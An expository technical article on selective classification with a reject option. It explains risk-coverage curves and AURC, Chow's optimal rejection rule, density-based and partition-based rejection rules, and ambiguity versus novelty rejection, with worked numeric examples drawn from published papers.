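# Selective classification with rejection rules for high-dimensional inputs

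## When should an ideal classifier abstain?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a species for a photograph. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when its label is little better than a guess. Selective classification also lets the classifier abstain, so that a doctor or a slower, more thorough system can handle the inputs it would probably get wrong.

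Engineers building machines to read printed characters were already studying selective classification in the 1950s, and many authors still call it classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the newer name in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* and focused on the trade-off in which a classifier can make fewer errors among its answers by answering fewer inputs. They point to medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as fields where people can accept partial answers but not a high error rate.

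The rejection rule decides when the system abstains. Older rules estimate how common an input is, or how mixed the labels are among similar inputs. Both estimates need many examples close to the input, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and hardly any two photographs are that close. Newer rules use the outputs of a trained neural network, or the features it computes to produce them. Before comparing these rules, it helps to know what the best possible rule would do, which can be worked out exactly if the relevant probabilities are known.

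### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

A selective classifier is a pair. The classifier $f$ gives a label to every input $x$, and the selection function $g$ equals 1 where the pair answers and 0 where it abstains. In practice $g$ usually compares a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right, with a threshold, and the classifier abstains below it. Two quantities describe the result:

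$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Counting the answers and errors on a test set gives both.

In this example, ten test predictions are sorted from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. As the threshold falls, the classifier accepts the predictions one at a time. The last column gives the selective risk for an oracle, a hypothetical score that ranks all three errors last.

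| Answers given | Confidence of the newest | Newest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
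| 9 | 0.62 | right | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Risk does not have to fall steadily as the classifier abstains more often. Here the error rate rises from 14% at coverage 0.7 to 20% at coverage 0.5, because the mistake in fifth place is one of five answers instead of one of seven. With thousands of test points the curve is usually smoother. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's error rate was about 29% when it classified all 10,000 test images and about 6% when it classified only the half it was most confident about.

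The usual one-number summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For ranked predictions it is the mean of the selective risks, which is 0.128 in the table. AURC depends on both how often the classifier errs and how well the confidence score ranks those errors. Even an oracle that ranks them perfectly has an AURC above zero, because full coverage includes every error. The oracle's AURC in the table is 0.065. In large samples, Geifman and colleagues approximate it by $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate at full coverage. This gives about 0.005 for a classifier with 10% errors, while their CIFAR-100 network had an oracle AURC of 0.048. Two classifiers that both rank their errors perfectly can therefore differ ninefold in AURC.

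Geifman and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the oracle's area, which leaves an "excess" AURC of 0.063 for the ten predictions. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, also divide by the distance between the oracle and a random ranking. A random ranking has an expected selective risk of $r$ at every coverage, so its area is simply $r$:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}} = \frac{0.128 - 0.065}{0.300 - 0.065} \approx 0.27$$

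An oracle has a normalised AURC of 0, a random ranking averages 1, and a ranking worse than random scores above 1. Normalised AURC is better than plain AURC for comparing confidence scores. Someone choosing a whole system to deploy should still look at plain AURC, because the normalised version doesn't measure how accurate the classifier is.

Both versions weight confident errors heavily. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is equivalent to an error rate with a weight on each prediction. The table of ten predictions shows where the weights come from. An error in first place enters all ten selective risks, while one in last place enters only the tenth, and the first-place error counts about 29 times as much.

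Comparing scores by AURC alone can mislead. Suppose a second score ranks the same classifier's errors in second, ninth and tenth place. Its AURC is 0.224, far worse than the first score's 0.128. Yet at coverage 0.8 its selective risk is 0.125, half the first score's 0.250, so a clinic that has to answer 80% of its cases should prefer it. Cattelan and Silva point out that when two curves cross, the area does not show which system is better at the operating point that matters. One remedy is to fix an error rate and compare coverage. Of two image classifiers in their paper, one could answer 61.9% of inputs at a 2% error rate, and the other only 36.2%.

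AURC also depends on how the code handles tied scores. Networks often give many inputs exactly the same score, especially 0 or 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one published AURC implementation that treated tied predictions as separate steps, so their arbitrary order added noise. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the curve can reach, which unfairly favored methods with many inputs tied at the highest score. The paper's own implementation takes one step per distinct score and carries the last risk down to zero coverage. AURC figures from different papers may therefore not be exactly comparable.

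### Chow's rule

Suppose we know the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each label $y$ for every input $x$. Chow (1957) started from this assumption when studying the recognition of printed characters from an electrical signal. Chow took the statistics of the noise as given and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. El-Yaniv and Wiener credit Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers with solving the case where the distribution is fully known.

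Charge 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one, and $c$ for an abstention. If the classifier answers $\hat{y}$, its expected cost at $x$ is the probability that $\hat{y}$ is wrong, $1 - p(\hat{y} \mid x)$. The cheapest answer is the most probable label, at a cost of $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the true label turns out to be. So the classifier should abstain exactly when

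$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c$$

and at equality it makes no difference. The total expected cost is an average over inputs of these separate costs, so a rule that picks the cheaper option at every input has the lowest total that any rule can reach.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c = 0.2$. The classifier should then answer only when its top probability is at least 0.8. If the best label has probability 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 for abstaining. At 0.7 the expected loss of answering is 0.3, so abstaining reduces it by 0.1. With two labels the top probability is never below 0.5, so the classifier should always answer if $c$ is greater than 0.5.

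The same rule applies when errors have unequal losses, with the expected loss of the best answer in place of the probability of error. Suppose the loss is 5 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for abstaining, and a patient has a 10% chance of being ill. The expected loss is 0.5 for declaring the patient healthy and 0.9 for declaring the patient ill, so abstaining is better than either, even though "healthy" is 90% likely to be correct. The rest of the analysis assumes equal losses, where expected loss and probability of error are the same.

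### Three formulations, one rule

Few users can put a number on the penalty for abstaining. A hospital may find it much easier to say that no more than 1% of automatic diagnoses may be wrong, or that its specialists have time to review 30% of the scans. Setting a penalty, limiting the error rate and limiting the share of rejected inputs are three different optimisation problems, and for a long time only the first had a known general solution. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that the same kind of rule solves all three. The classifier picks the most probable label, accepts it if the probability of error is below a threshold, rejects it if the probability is above the threshold, and accepts it with some fixed probability if the two are equal.

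An exchange argument gives the intuition. Suppose a selective classifier accepts some inputs with a 30% chance of error and rejects equally many with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups lowers the selective risk without changing coverage. No such swap can improve an optimal rule, so it must accept inputs in increasing order of their probability of error, up to some threshold. The three formulations differ only in how they set that threshold.

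If five kinds of input are equally common and the classifier's probabilities of error on them are 0.01, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.42, its overall error rate is 0.18 when it never abstains.

| Formulation | What the user fixes | What the rule optimises | Kinds accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | abstention cost of 0.2 | lowest expected cost | the three safest | 0.60 | 0.060 |
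| Bounded-improvement | selective risk of at most 0.10 | highest coverage | the three safest, and 60% of the fourth | 0.72 | 0.100 |
| Bounded-abstention | coverage of at least 0.70 | lowest selective risk | the three safest, and 50% of the fourth | 0.70 | 0.094 |

In the second row, the rule accepts some inputs with a 30% chance of error and still keeps the average error at 0.10, because the very safe inputs bring the average down. A user who wants a 10% error rate and therefore rejects every input with more than a 10% chance of error would accept two kinds of input and answer only 40% of cases. The fractions in the table arise because the rule randomly accepts some inputs at the threshold. When inputs vary continuously, there is normally no concentration of them exactly at the threshold, so the rule doesn't need to randomise.

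The proof holds for any fixed classifier, even a poor one. The best selection function thresholds the probability that the classifier is wrong at $x$, so one can add a rejection rule to an existing network without retraining it. A confidence score does not have to equal this probability. Franc and colleagues show that it need only put inputs in the same order, because one can adjust the threshold to the score's scale. Only the cost-based formulation requires more, because $c$ is on the probability scale and one must convert it into a value of the score. AURC is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is uniformly random.

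### The same rule as a ratio of densities

For a fixed classifier there is another way to write the ideal ranking. Let $\pi$ be the classifier's overall accuracy. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs among its correct predictions, that is, how thickly those inputs cluster around $x$, and let $p_w(x)$ be the density among its wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of being correct at $x$:

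$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_c(x)}{\pi\, p_c(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_w(x)}$$

Dividing this by the corresponding expression for a wrong prediction makes the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

The factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the same for every input, and the odds on the left rise with the probability of being correct, so ranking inputs by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by $p_c/p_w$. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the odds are 9 to 1 where the two densities are equal, and even where $p_w$ is nine times as large as $p_c$. With an abstention cost of 0.2, the classifier should answer when the odds are at least 4 to 1, which corresponds to a density ratio of at least 4/9.

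Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, also derive the ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. They treat "this prediction is correct" and "this prediction is wrong" as the hypotheses. The lemma then implies that, among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, thresholding $p_c/p_w$ accepts the fewest wrong ones. Thresholding any increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, works equally well.

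The ratio does not depend on how common an input is. If one input is a thousand times rarer than another among both correct and wrong predictions, the two have the same ratio and should be treated the same way. A classifier can be reliable on a rare input and close to guessing on a very common one. Any rule that rejects inputs for being rare therefore also assumes that errors concentrate where data are sparse.

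### Ambiguity and novelty

That assumption is often reasonable, and it corresponds to one of two standard reasons for abstaining, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Ambiguity rejection means abstaining because several labels are plausible for the input, as when a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7. Novelty rejection means abstaining because the input is unlike the training data. The survey lists several causes of novelty, including broken sensors, deliberately misleading inputs, gradual drift in the data, and the fact that no training set contains every situation. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, give a medical example in which a rejector withholds predictions for patients younger than any in the training set.

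More data helps with novelty much more than with ambiguity. If two classes overlap in the available measurements, more examples will only pin down the overlap more precisely, whereas examples of young patients would remove the reason for rejecting them. Ruggieri and Pugnana therefore link ambiguity to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from irreducible randomness in the labels, and novelty to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The surveys define ambiguity slightly differently. Hendrickx and colleagues also include the errors of a model too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight line between classes separated by a curve. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the choice of model as a separate problem, which they address by handing the input to a different model.

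Chow's rule contains only ambiguity. Someone who knows $p(y \mid x)$ everywhere knows it for the strangest input too, and has no use for the question of whether a similar one turned up in training. The same goes for covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the set of labels stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats meets paintings of cats. If the label probabilities at each input stay put, the cost-based rule stays put as well, although its coverage and selective risk will move with the mix of inputs. Novelty becomes a reason to abstain because real classifiers have only estimates, and the estimates are worst where they have seen least. (An input that belongs to none of the labels is a harder case, since every answer to it is wrong and the probabilities over the known labels cannot express that.)

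### The probabilities have to come from data

El-Yaniv and Wiener's results illustrate how much the ideal rule depends on knowing the true label probabilities. They study a noise-free setting in which each input has exactly one possible label, so the top probability is always 1 and Chow's rule would never abstain. Their learner knows only that the true labelling belongs to a given class of candidates, and it must never make an error. Its best strategy is to reject every input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree. With finitely many candidates, the rejected share shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, an infinite class, some input distributions force the learner to reject everything. Requiring certainty of zero errors is extreme, and few users would do so, but every rejection in this setting happens because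 the learner does not know the labelling, since the labels themselves are unambiguous.

When $p(y \mid x)$ is unknown, people usually estimate it and apply Chow's rule as though the estimate were true. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule then no longer guarantees the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Some estimation errors are harmless. With $c = 0.2$, the classifier answers when the top probability is above 0.8, so estimating 0.85 when the true value is 0.95 changes nothing. Estimating 0.85 when the true value is 0.7 makes the classifier answer when it should abstain, which raises the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.3. Accuracy matters most near the threshold, but it requires many examples there. Measuring a probability of about 0.8 to within 0.05 by counting, with 95% confidence,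 takes roughly 250 labelled examples that all share that probability.

No photograph appears 250 times with a new label each time, so a practical rule has to use evidence from other inputs. It can estimate how densely the inputs of each class lie around $x$, pool the labels over a region of the input space, or fit a network to the entire training set and rely on its output at $x$.

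## How does a rule based on input density decide what to reject?

A density rule measures how densely the training inputs lie around a new input. It can estimate a separate density for each class and compare them to determine which labels are plausible. It can also pool the classes and reject any input in a region with very little training data. Many systems do both with the same estimates, but the two uses detect different problems, and one can reject an input that the other accepts.

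### From class densities to label probabilities

Let $P(y)$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $y$, and $p(x \mid y)$ the density of that class at $x$. Bayes' theorem turns these into the label probabilities that Chow's rule needs:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,p(x \mid y)}{\sum_j P(j)\,p(x \mid j)}$$

The denominator is the overall density $p(x)$, often called the mixture density. The class shares are easy to estimate by counting, but the class densities are harder to estimate.

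A kernel estimator, or Parzen window, places a small bump on every training example and averages them:

$$\hat p(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{n_y h^d} \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Class $y$ has $n_y$ examples, each with $d$ coordinates. $K$ is the shape of the bump (often a normal density), and $h$ is its width. If $h$ is too small, the estimate consists of spikes with gaps between them, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs neighbouring classes together.

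A nearest-neighbour estimator fixes the number of examples instead of the width. It grows a ball around $x$ until the ball holds the $k$ nearest of all $n$ training examples. If the ball has volume $V(x)$ and $k_y$ of its examples belong to class $y$, the estimates are

$$\hat p(x \mid y) = \frac{k_y}{n_y\,V(x)}, \qquad \hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V(x)}$$

Substituting these into Bayes' theorem, with $n_y/n$ as the class share, cancels the volume and leaves $\hat p(y \mid x) = k_y/k$, the fraction of neighbours with label $y$. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, notes that Cover and Hart proved this fraction converges to the true probability in the limit of large samples, where the nearest neighbour also comes arbitrarily close to $x$. In a finite training set, the neighbours may be far away, so several methods in Dalitz's survey give closer neighbours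 more weight.

The volume is the only part of the estimate that depends on how sparse the data are, and it has cancelled. An input far outside the training data still has $k$ nearest neighbours, and if they all share a label, that label's estimated probability is 1. Kernel estimates have a similar problem. Suppose the nearest example of one class is 5.0 units away, the nearest example of the other is 5.2 units away, and the bumps are normal with $h = 0.3$. The closer example then counts more than 80,000 times as much, so its label gets an estimated probability of almost 1 even though it is only slightly closer.

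One can also assume a shape for each class's density. Jrad, Grall-Maës and Beauseroy (2009) fitted each class with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal densities, and found in two simulations that the resulting rejection rule compared well with one built on Parzen windows. All these methods describe the whole input space, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that ambiguity rejection only requires accuracy near the boundaries between classes, and novelty rejection only requires finding the sparse regions. The number of examples needed to describe the whole space rises steeply with the number of coordinates.

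### Rejecting inputs where data are sparse

A classifier divides its label probabilities among the known classes, even when an input belongs to none of them. Dalitz gives the example of a broken symbol in a nineteenth-century book of Greek chant. A program that cuts the page into separate shapes will pass each fragment to the classifier, which can only assign probabilities to whole symbols.

In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson proposed a second ground for rejection to deal with such cases. They called it the distance reject, as opposed to the ambiguity reject of Chow's rule, and Le Capitaine and Frélicot credit them with being the first to threshold the mixture density in this way. The classifier abstains when

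$$\hat p(x) < t$$

for some threshold $t$. The nearest-neighbour version rejects $x$ when its average distance to the $k$ nearest training examples is too large. This uses the information that cancelled out of $k_y/k$.

Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) combined both kinds of rejection in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had sensor data from only two converters, a fresh one and one so worn that the car was at its legal emission limit, because ageing more on an engine bench would have cost too much. They used Parzen windows to estimate a density for each class from four measured features. With an abstention cost of 0.3, the system needed a label probability above 0.7 to choose between "good" and "bad", and it also rejected any input with an estimated density below 0.02. A half-worn converter resembles neither reference,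 so the density threshold can keep the system from calling it good or bad. The paper shows how to build such a system but reports no false alarm rates, so readers can't judge how well it works.

Thresholding the mixture density can reject typical members of a rare class. Suppose there are two classes, both normal with unit variance and far apart, and one makes up 0.1% of inputs. The mixture density at the centre of the rare class is about 0.0004, so a threshold of 0.001 would reject even its most typical members. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a variant that instead thresholds the largest class density, $\max_y p(x \mid y)$. This is about 0.4 at the centre of either class, so the variant treats typical members of rare and common classes alike.

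### Two classes on a line

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and there are two equally likely classes, both normally distributed with unit variance, with means of −1 and +1. The odds in favour of the +1 class are $e^{2x}$, so the ideal classifier chooses +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones.

| Input $x$ | Overall density | Probability that the best label is wrong | Chow's rule, $c = 0.2$ | Density threshold of 0.001 |
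|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | abstain | answer |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 | answer | answer |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | 0.000006 | answer | abstain |

The density threshold accepts an input at 0, where the density is highest, even though both labels are equally likely there. It rejects an input at 6, where the density is about 325,000 times lower, even though the label is almost certain. Chow's rule makes the opposite decision at both points.

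If every test input comes from these two classes, the density threshold does worse than rejecting inputs at random. Both the density and the probability of error fall steadily as the input moves away from 0 in either direction, so rejecting the lowest-density inputs removes the inputs the classifier is most likely to get right. The classifier's error rate is 15.9% when it always answers, and rejecting a third of the inputs at random would leave that rate unchanged. Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ rejects the third of inputs closest to 0 and lowers the error rate on the rest to 6.8%. Rejecting the same share by low density raises it to 22.8%.

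Real systems use estimated densities, which can be far off in the tails. With 1,000 training examples and $k = 50$, the 50 nearest neighbours of $x = 6$ typically lie between about 2.3 and 4, and nearly all belong to the +1 class. The estimated label probability is therefore correctly close to 1, but the estimated density is about 0.007, roughly 9,000 times too high. If the largest training value is 4.0, a normal kernel with $h = 0.3$ gives a density at 6 that is about 2.5 million times too low. Both estimates are still far lower at 6 than at 0, so either can be used with a threshold set on its own scale, for instance by choosing what share of held-out training-like inputs to reject.

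### When low density is a good reason to reject

Only about one in 3.5 million inputs from these two classes would be at least 6 away from 0. Someone who sees a 6 might therefore suspect that it came from somewhere else, such as a faulty instrument. Whether that suspicion justifies abstaining depends on how common faults are and what readings they produce.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs are outliers with density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and the rest come from the training distribution with density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the best label is wrong for a familiar input at $x$. Any answer to an outlier is wrong, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$ on any input. Weighting each case by how often it occurs at $x$, the two options cost

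$$\text{answer: } (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

$$\text{abstain: } c\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\big]$$

The classifier should abstain when answering costs more. Dividing through by $(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$e(x) + (1-c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c$$

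Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this result in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their version, the user limits the share of rejected inputs and decides how much answering an outlier matters relative to misclassifying a familiar input. With no outliers, the second term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule. If the user cares only about catching outliers, the first term vanishes and the rule compares $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ with a threshold.

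The combined rule is still Chow's rule in a sense, because it abstains when the total probability of a wrong answer exceeds $c$, counting every answer to an outlier as wrong. The earlier version used only the probability of a wrong label given that the input came from the training distribution.

Suppose 1% of inputs are outliers spread evenly between −10 and 10, and $c = 0.2$. An input at $x = 6$ is now an outlier with a probability of about 99.9%, so the classifier should abstain, even though the label would be almost certain if the input were familiar. At $x = 0$ the outlier term adds less than 0.002, and the classifier abstains because the two labels are equally likely. The best rule answers inputs between about 0.7 and 4.0 on either side of 0, so both of the original reasons for rejecting are correct here, ambiguity near 0 and unfamiliarity far from it.

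Narasimhan and colleagues use the rule to show that a fixed threshold on the top label probability is not enough when there are outliers, because that probability can be close to 1 at an input where $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$. They show that such a threshold can do arbitrarily badly even when the outliers come from classes that were missing from training, which might seem an easy case.

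The best rule combines the two kinds of evidence by adding the two terms, and it rejects an input if their sum exceeds the abstention cost. If $e(x)$ is 0.15 and the outlier term is 0.08, their sum exceeds an abstention cost of 0.2, though neither term does alone. The simplest method in the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues instead rejects an input if either an ambiguity rejector or a novelty rejector would reject it. An earlier method called SIRC multiplies a confidence score by a function of an outlier score, and Narasimhan and colleagues point out that this isn't the form of the optimal rule either. Although the theory favors their own additive method, they describe it only as competitive with SIRC in their image classification experiments.

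### What the rule assumes about outliers

The density threshold of Dubuisson and Masson follows from the combined rule if $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same everywhere and errors on familiar inputs don't count. Boatas and colleagues make the connection explicit by treating the unknown class as uniform over a region of volume $V$ and choosing whichever of "known" and "unknown" is more probable. The input counts as unknown when

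$$p_{\text{in}}(x) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,V}$$

We can work backwards from a density threshold to the share of outliers it assumes. For inputs on the line from −10 to 10, a threshold of 0.001 is correct if about 2% of inputs are outliers spread uniformly over that range. Boatas and colleagues concede that the assumption of uniformity is wrong, and that the region is difficult to choose when there are many features.

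If the outliers are not uniformly distributed, low density may be no reason to reject. Suppose the only fault is a sensor that sticks at 2, and 1% of readings are stuck ones, normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At exactly 2, the density of familiar inputs is high and the label would normally be clear, but about 77% of the readings there come from the fault, so the classifier should abstain. At 6 it should answer, because the fault never produces a 6. A density threshold gets both cases wrong. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the scale of measurement, since stretching part of the input space lowers the density there. The ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ does not change, because stretching changes both densities by the same factor.

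Someone has to supply $p_{\text{out}}$, or at least its ratio to $p_{\text{in}}$, along with the share of outliers and the penalty for answering on an outlier, because the training data contain no information about any of these. Dalitz similarly explains that one can't just add "unknown" as an extra class because there are no training examples from which to estimate its distribution.

Narasimhan and colleagues consider two ways around the problem. If only familiar data are available, they use an existing outlier score in place of $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, which amounts to assuming that the score is a good stand-in for the ratio. Their other approach uses a "wild" sample, an unlabelled mix of familiar inputs and outliers that a company might collect from a system already in use. If a share $a$ of that sample is familiar, then

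$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = a + (1-a)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

and anyone who can estimate the left-hand side and knows $a$ can solve for the ratio. This replaces a guess about outliers with data, but it works only if future outliers resemble the ones in the sample.

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that using estimates increases the loss by at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the average error in the label probabilities and the other to the average error in the density ratio. In the example on the line, an error in the density ratio can change the decision. With uniform outliers, the true density at 6 makes the outlier term about 540, far above the abstention cost of 0.2. The nearest-neighbour estimate with $k = 50$ makes it only 0.06, so the classifier would answer an input that is 99.9% likely to be an outlier. With $k = 10$,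 the term is about 0.24 and the classifier would abstain. The combined rule needs an accurate density ratio because it adds the ratio to a probability, whereas a plain density threshold only needs to rank inputs correctly.

### Comparing the data with an idealised distribution

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, also reject inputs by a ratio of densities, but without using outliers. They start with a trained classifier and look for an idealised input distribution that is close to the real one but on which the classifier would do well. The classifier abstains on inputs whose density is much lower under the idealised distribution than under the real one.

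Let $L(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss at $x$ and $p(x)$ the density of the data. In the simplest version, the idealised density $q$ minimises

$$E_q[L(x)] + \lambda\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Without it, $q$ would put all its weight on the inputs with the smallest loss. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one input to another can't help, which means that $L(x) + \lambda \ln(q(x)/p(x))$ must be the same everywhere. Solving for the ratio gives

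$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{e^{-L(x)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{-L(x)/\lambda}$ over the data, which makes $q$ add up to one. The classifier abstains when this ratio is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Taking logarithms, that is the same as abstaining when

$$L(x) \ge -\lambda \ln(\tau Z)$$

If $L(x)$ is the probability of error, choosing $\tau = e^{-c/\lambda}/Z$ makes the right-hand side equal to $c$, which gives Chow's rule, apart from ties. Changing $\lambda$ changes the ratios, but the decisions stay the same if $\tau$ is recomputed from this formula.

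The earlier comparison of the three formulations used five equally common kinds of input, with error probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.42. Setting both $\lambda$ and $c$ to 0.2 gives these kinds ratios of about 1.81, 1.48, 1.05, 0.43 and 0.23, and gives a threshold of 0.70. The classifier again answers only the three safest kinds, whose ratios are above the threshold.

This ratio does not depend on how common an input is, except through the constant $Z$. In the example of two normal classes, the classifier would answer at 6 and abstain at 0. So although $q/p$ and $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ are both density ratios, the rule derived from the idealised distribution rejects only ambiguous inputs and would not protect against the faulty instrument.

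In practice Soen and colleagues calculate $L(x)$ from the network's own label probabilities, without estimating a density of inputs. They first apply temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted constant to make its probabilities more realistic. They tested the method on gas-sensor readings, human movement data and handwritten digits, both with clean training labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. Overall, it matched or beat four other methods, one that adds a rejector to a trained classifier and three that train both together, though those three could do better on the digits with flipped labels. A second version of the method, with a different measure of closeness between $q$ and $p$, gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage, as one would expect, since both versions rank inputs by the same expected loss. Soen and colleagues acknowledge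 that relying on the classifier's probabilities is a limitation. If the network is confidently wrong at $x$, the estimated loss there is low, and the idealised distribution gives that input extra weight.

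## How does a rule that divides the input space decide what to reject?

A partition rule divides the input space into regions and makes one decision for each region, usually by counting the training labels inside it. It only has to estimate how mixed the labels are nearby, not how common an input is. The regions can be cells of a grid, cells that an algorithm splits as it collects labels, or sets of inputs that share the same nearest training examples. Agreement rules instead draw the regions by checking where all the classifiers that fit the training data give the same label.

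### Counting labels in one cell

Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and the abstention cost is again 0.2, which sets Chow's threshold at 0.8. A cell contains $n$ training examples, and a fraction $\hat p$ of them are positive. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this fraction is likely to be from the true frequency $p$ in the cell:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $n = \ln(40)/(2t^2)$. For $t = 0.1$ this is 184.4, so 185 examples are enough to estimate the frequency to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A cautious rule answers only if the whole confidence interval is above the threshold.

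| Examples in the cell | Positive examples | Frequency | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 176 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | answer "positive" |
| 185 | 157 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | abstain |
| 185 | 120 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | abstain |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.57 to 1 | abstain |
| 0 | 0 | unknown | 0 to 1 | abstain |

The rule rejects both the cell with a frequency of 0.65 and the empty cell, but for different reasons. It rejects the first for ambiguity, because the whole interval lies below 0.8 and the data show that the labels are too mixed for either answer. Another thousand examples would probably narrow the interval without changing the decision. The empty cell may well be purely positive, and the rule rejects it only for lack of evidence, which is a form of novelty rejection. If 47 examples arrived and were all positive, the whole interval would lie above 0.8 and the rule would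 answer.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible frequency, including 0.5, where counts vary most. It requires 738 examples to measure a frequency to within 0.05, compared with the roughly 250 estimated earlier for a probability of about 0.8. The lower end of an exact binomial interval would exceed 0.8 after 17 positive examples in a row, rather than the 47 needed with Hoeffding's inequality.

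### Choosing the size of the cells

The interval describes the average over a cell, which can hide differences inside it. If 99% of the labels are positive in the left half of a cell and 61% in the right half, the average is 80%. The classifier should answer on the left and abstain on the right, but it can't distinguish the two halves using a single count for the whole cell.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, divide the input space into equal cubes and split the error in estimating the label probability into two parts. One is the noise from counting a limited number of labels, and the other is the difference between the average label probability in the cube and the probability at the input itself. Larger cubes contain more examples, which reduces the noise, but the label probability can vary more inside them.

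The method chooses the cube size separately for each input. It takes the largest cube whose label frequency differs from that of every smaller cube around the same input by at most four times the smaller cube's noise bound. A larger difference suggests that the label probability changes inside the big cube. The method then uses unlabelled inputs to work out how many of the most ambiguous cases it can reject without exceeding the user's limit.

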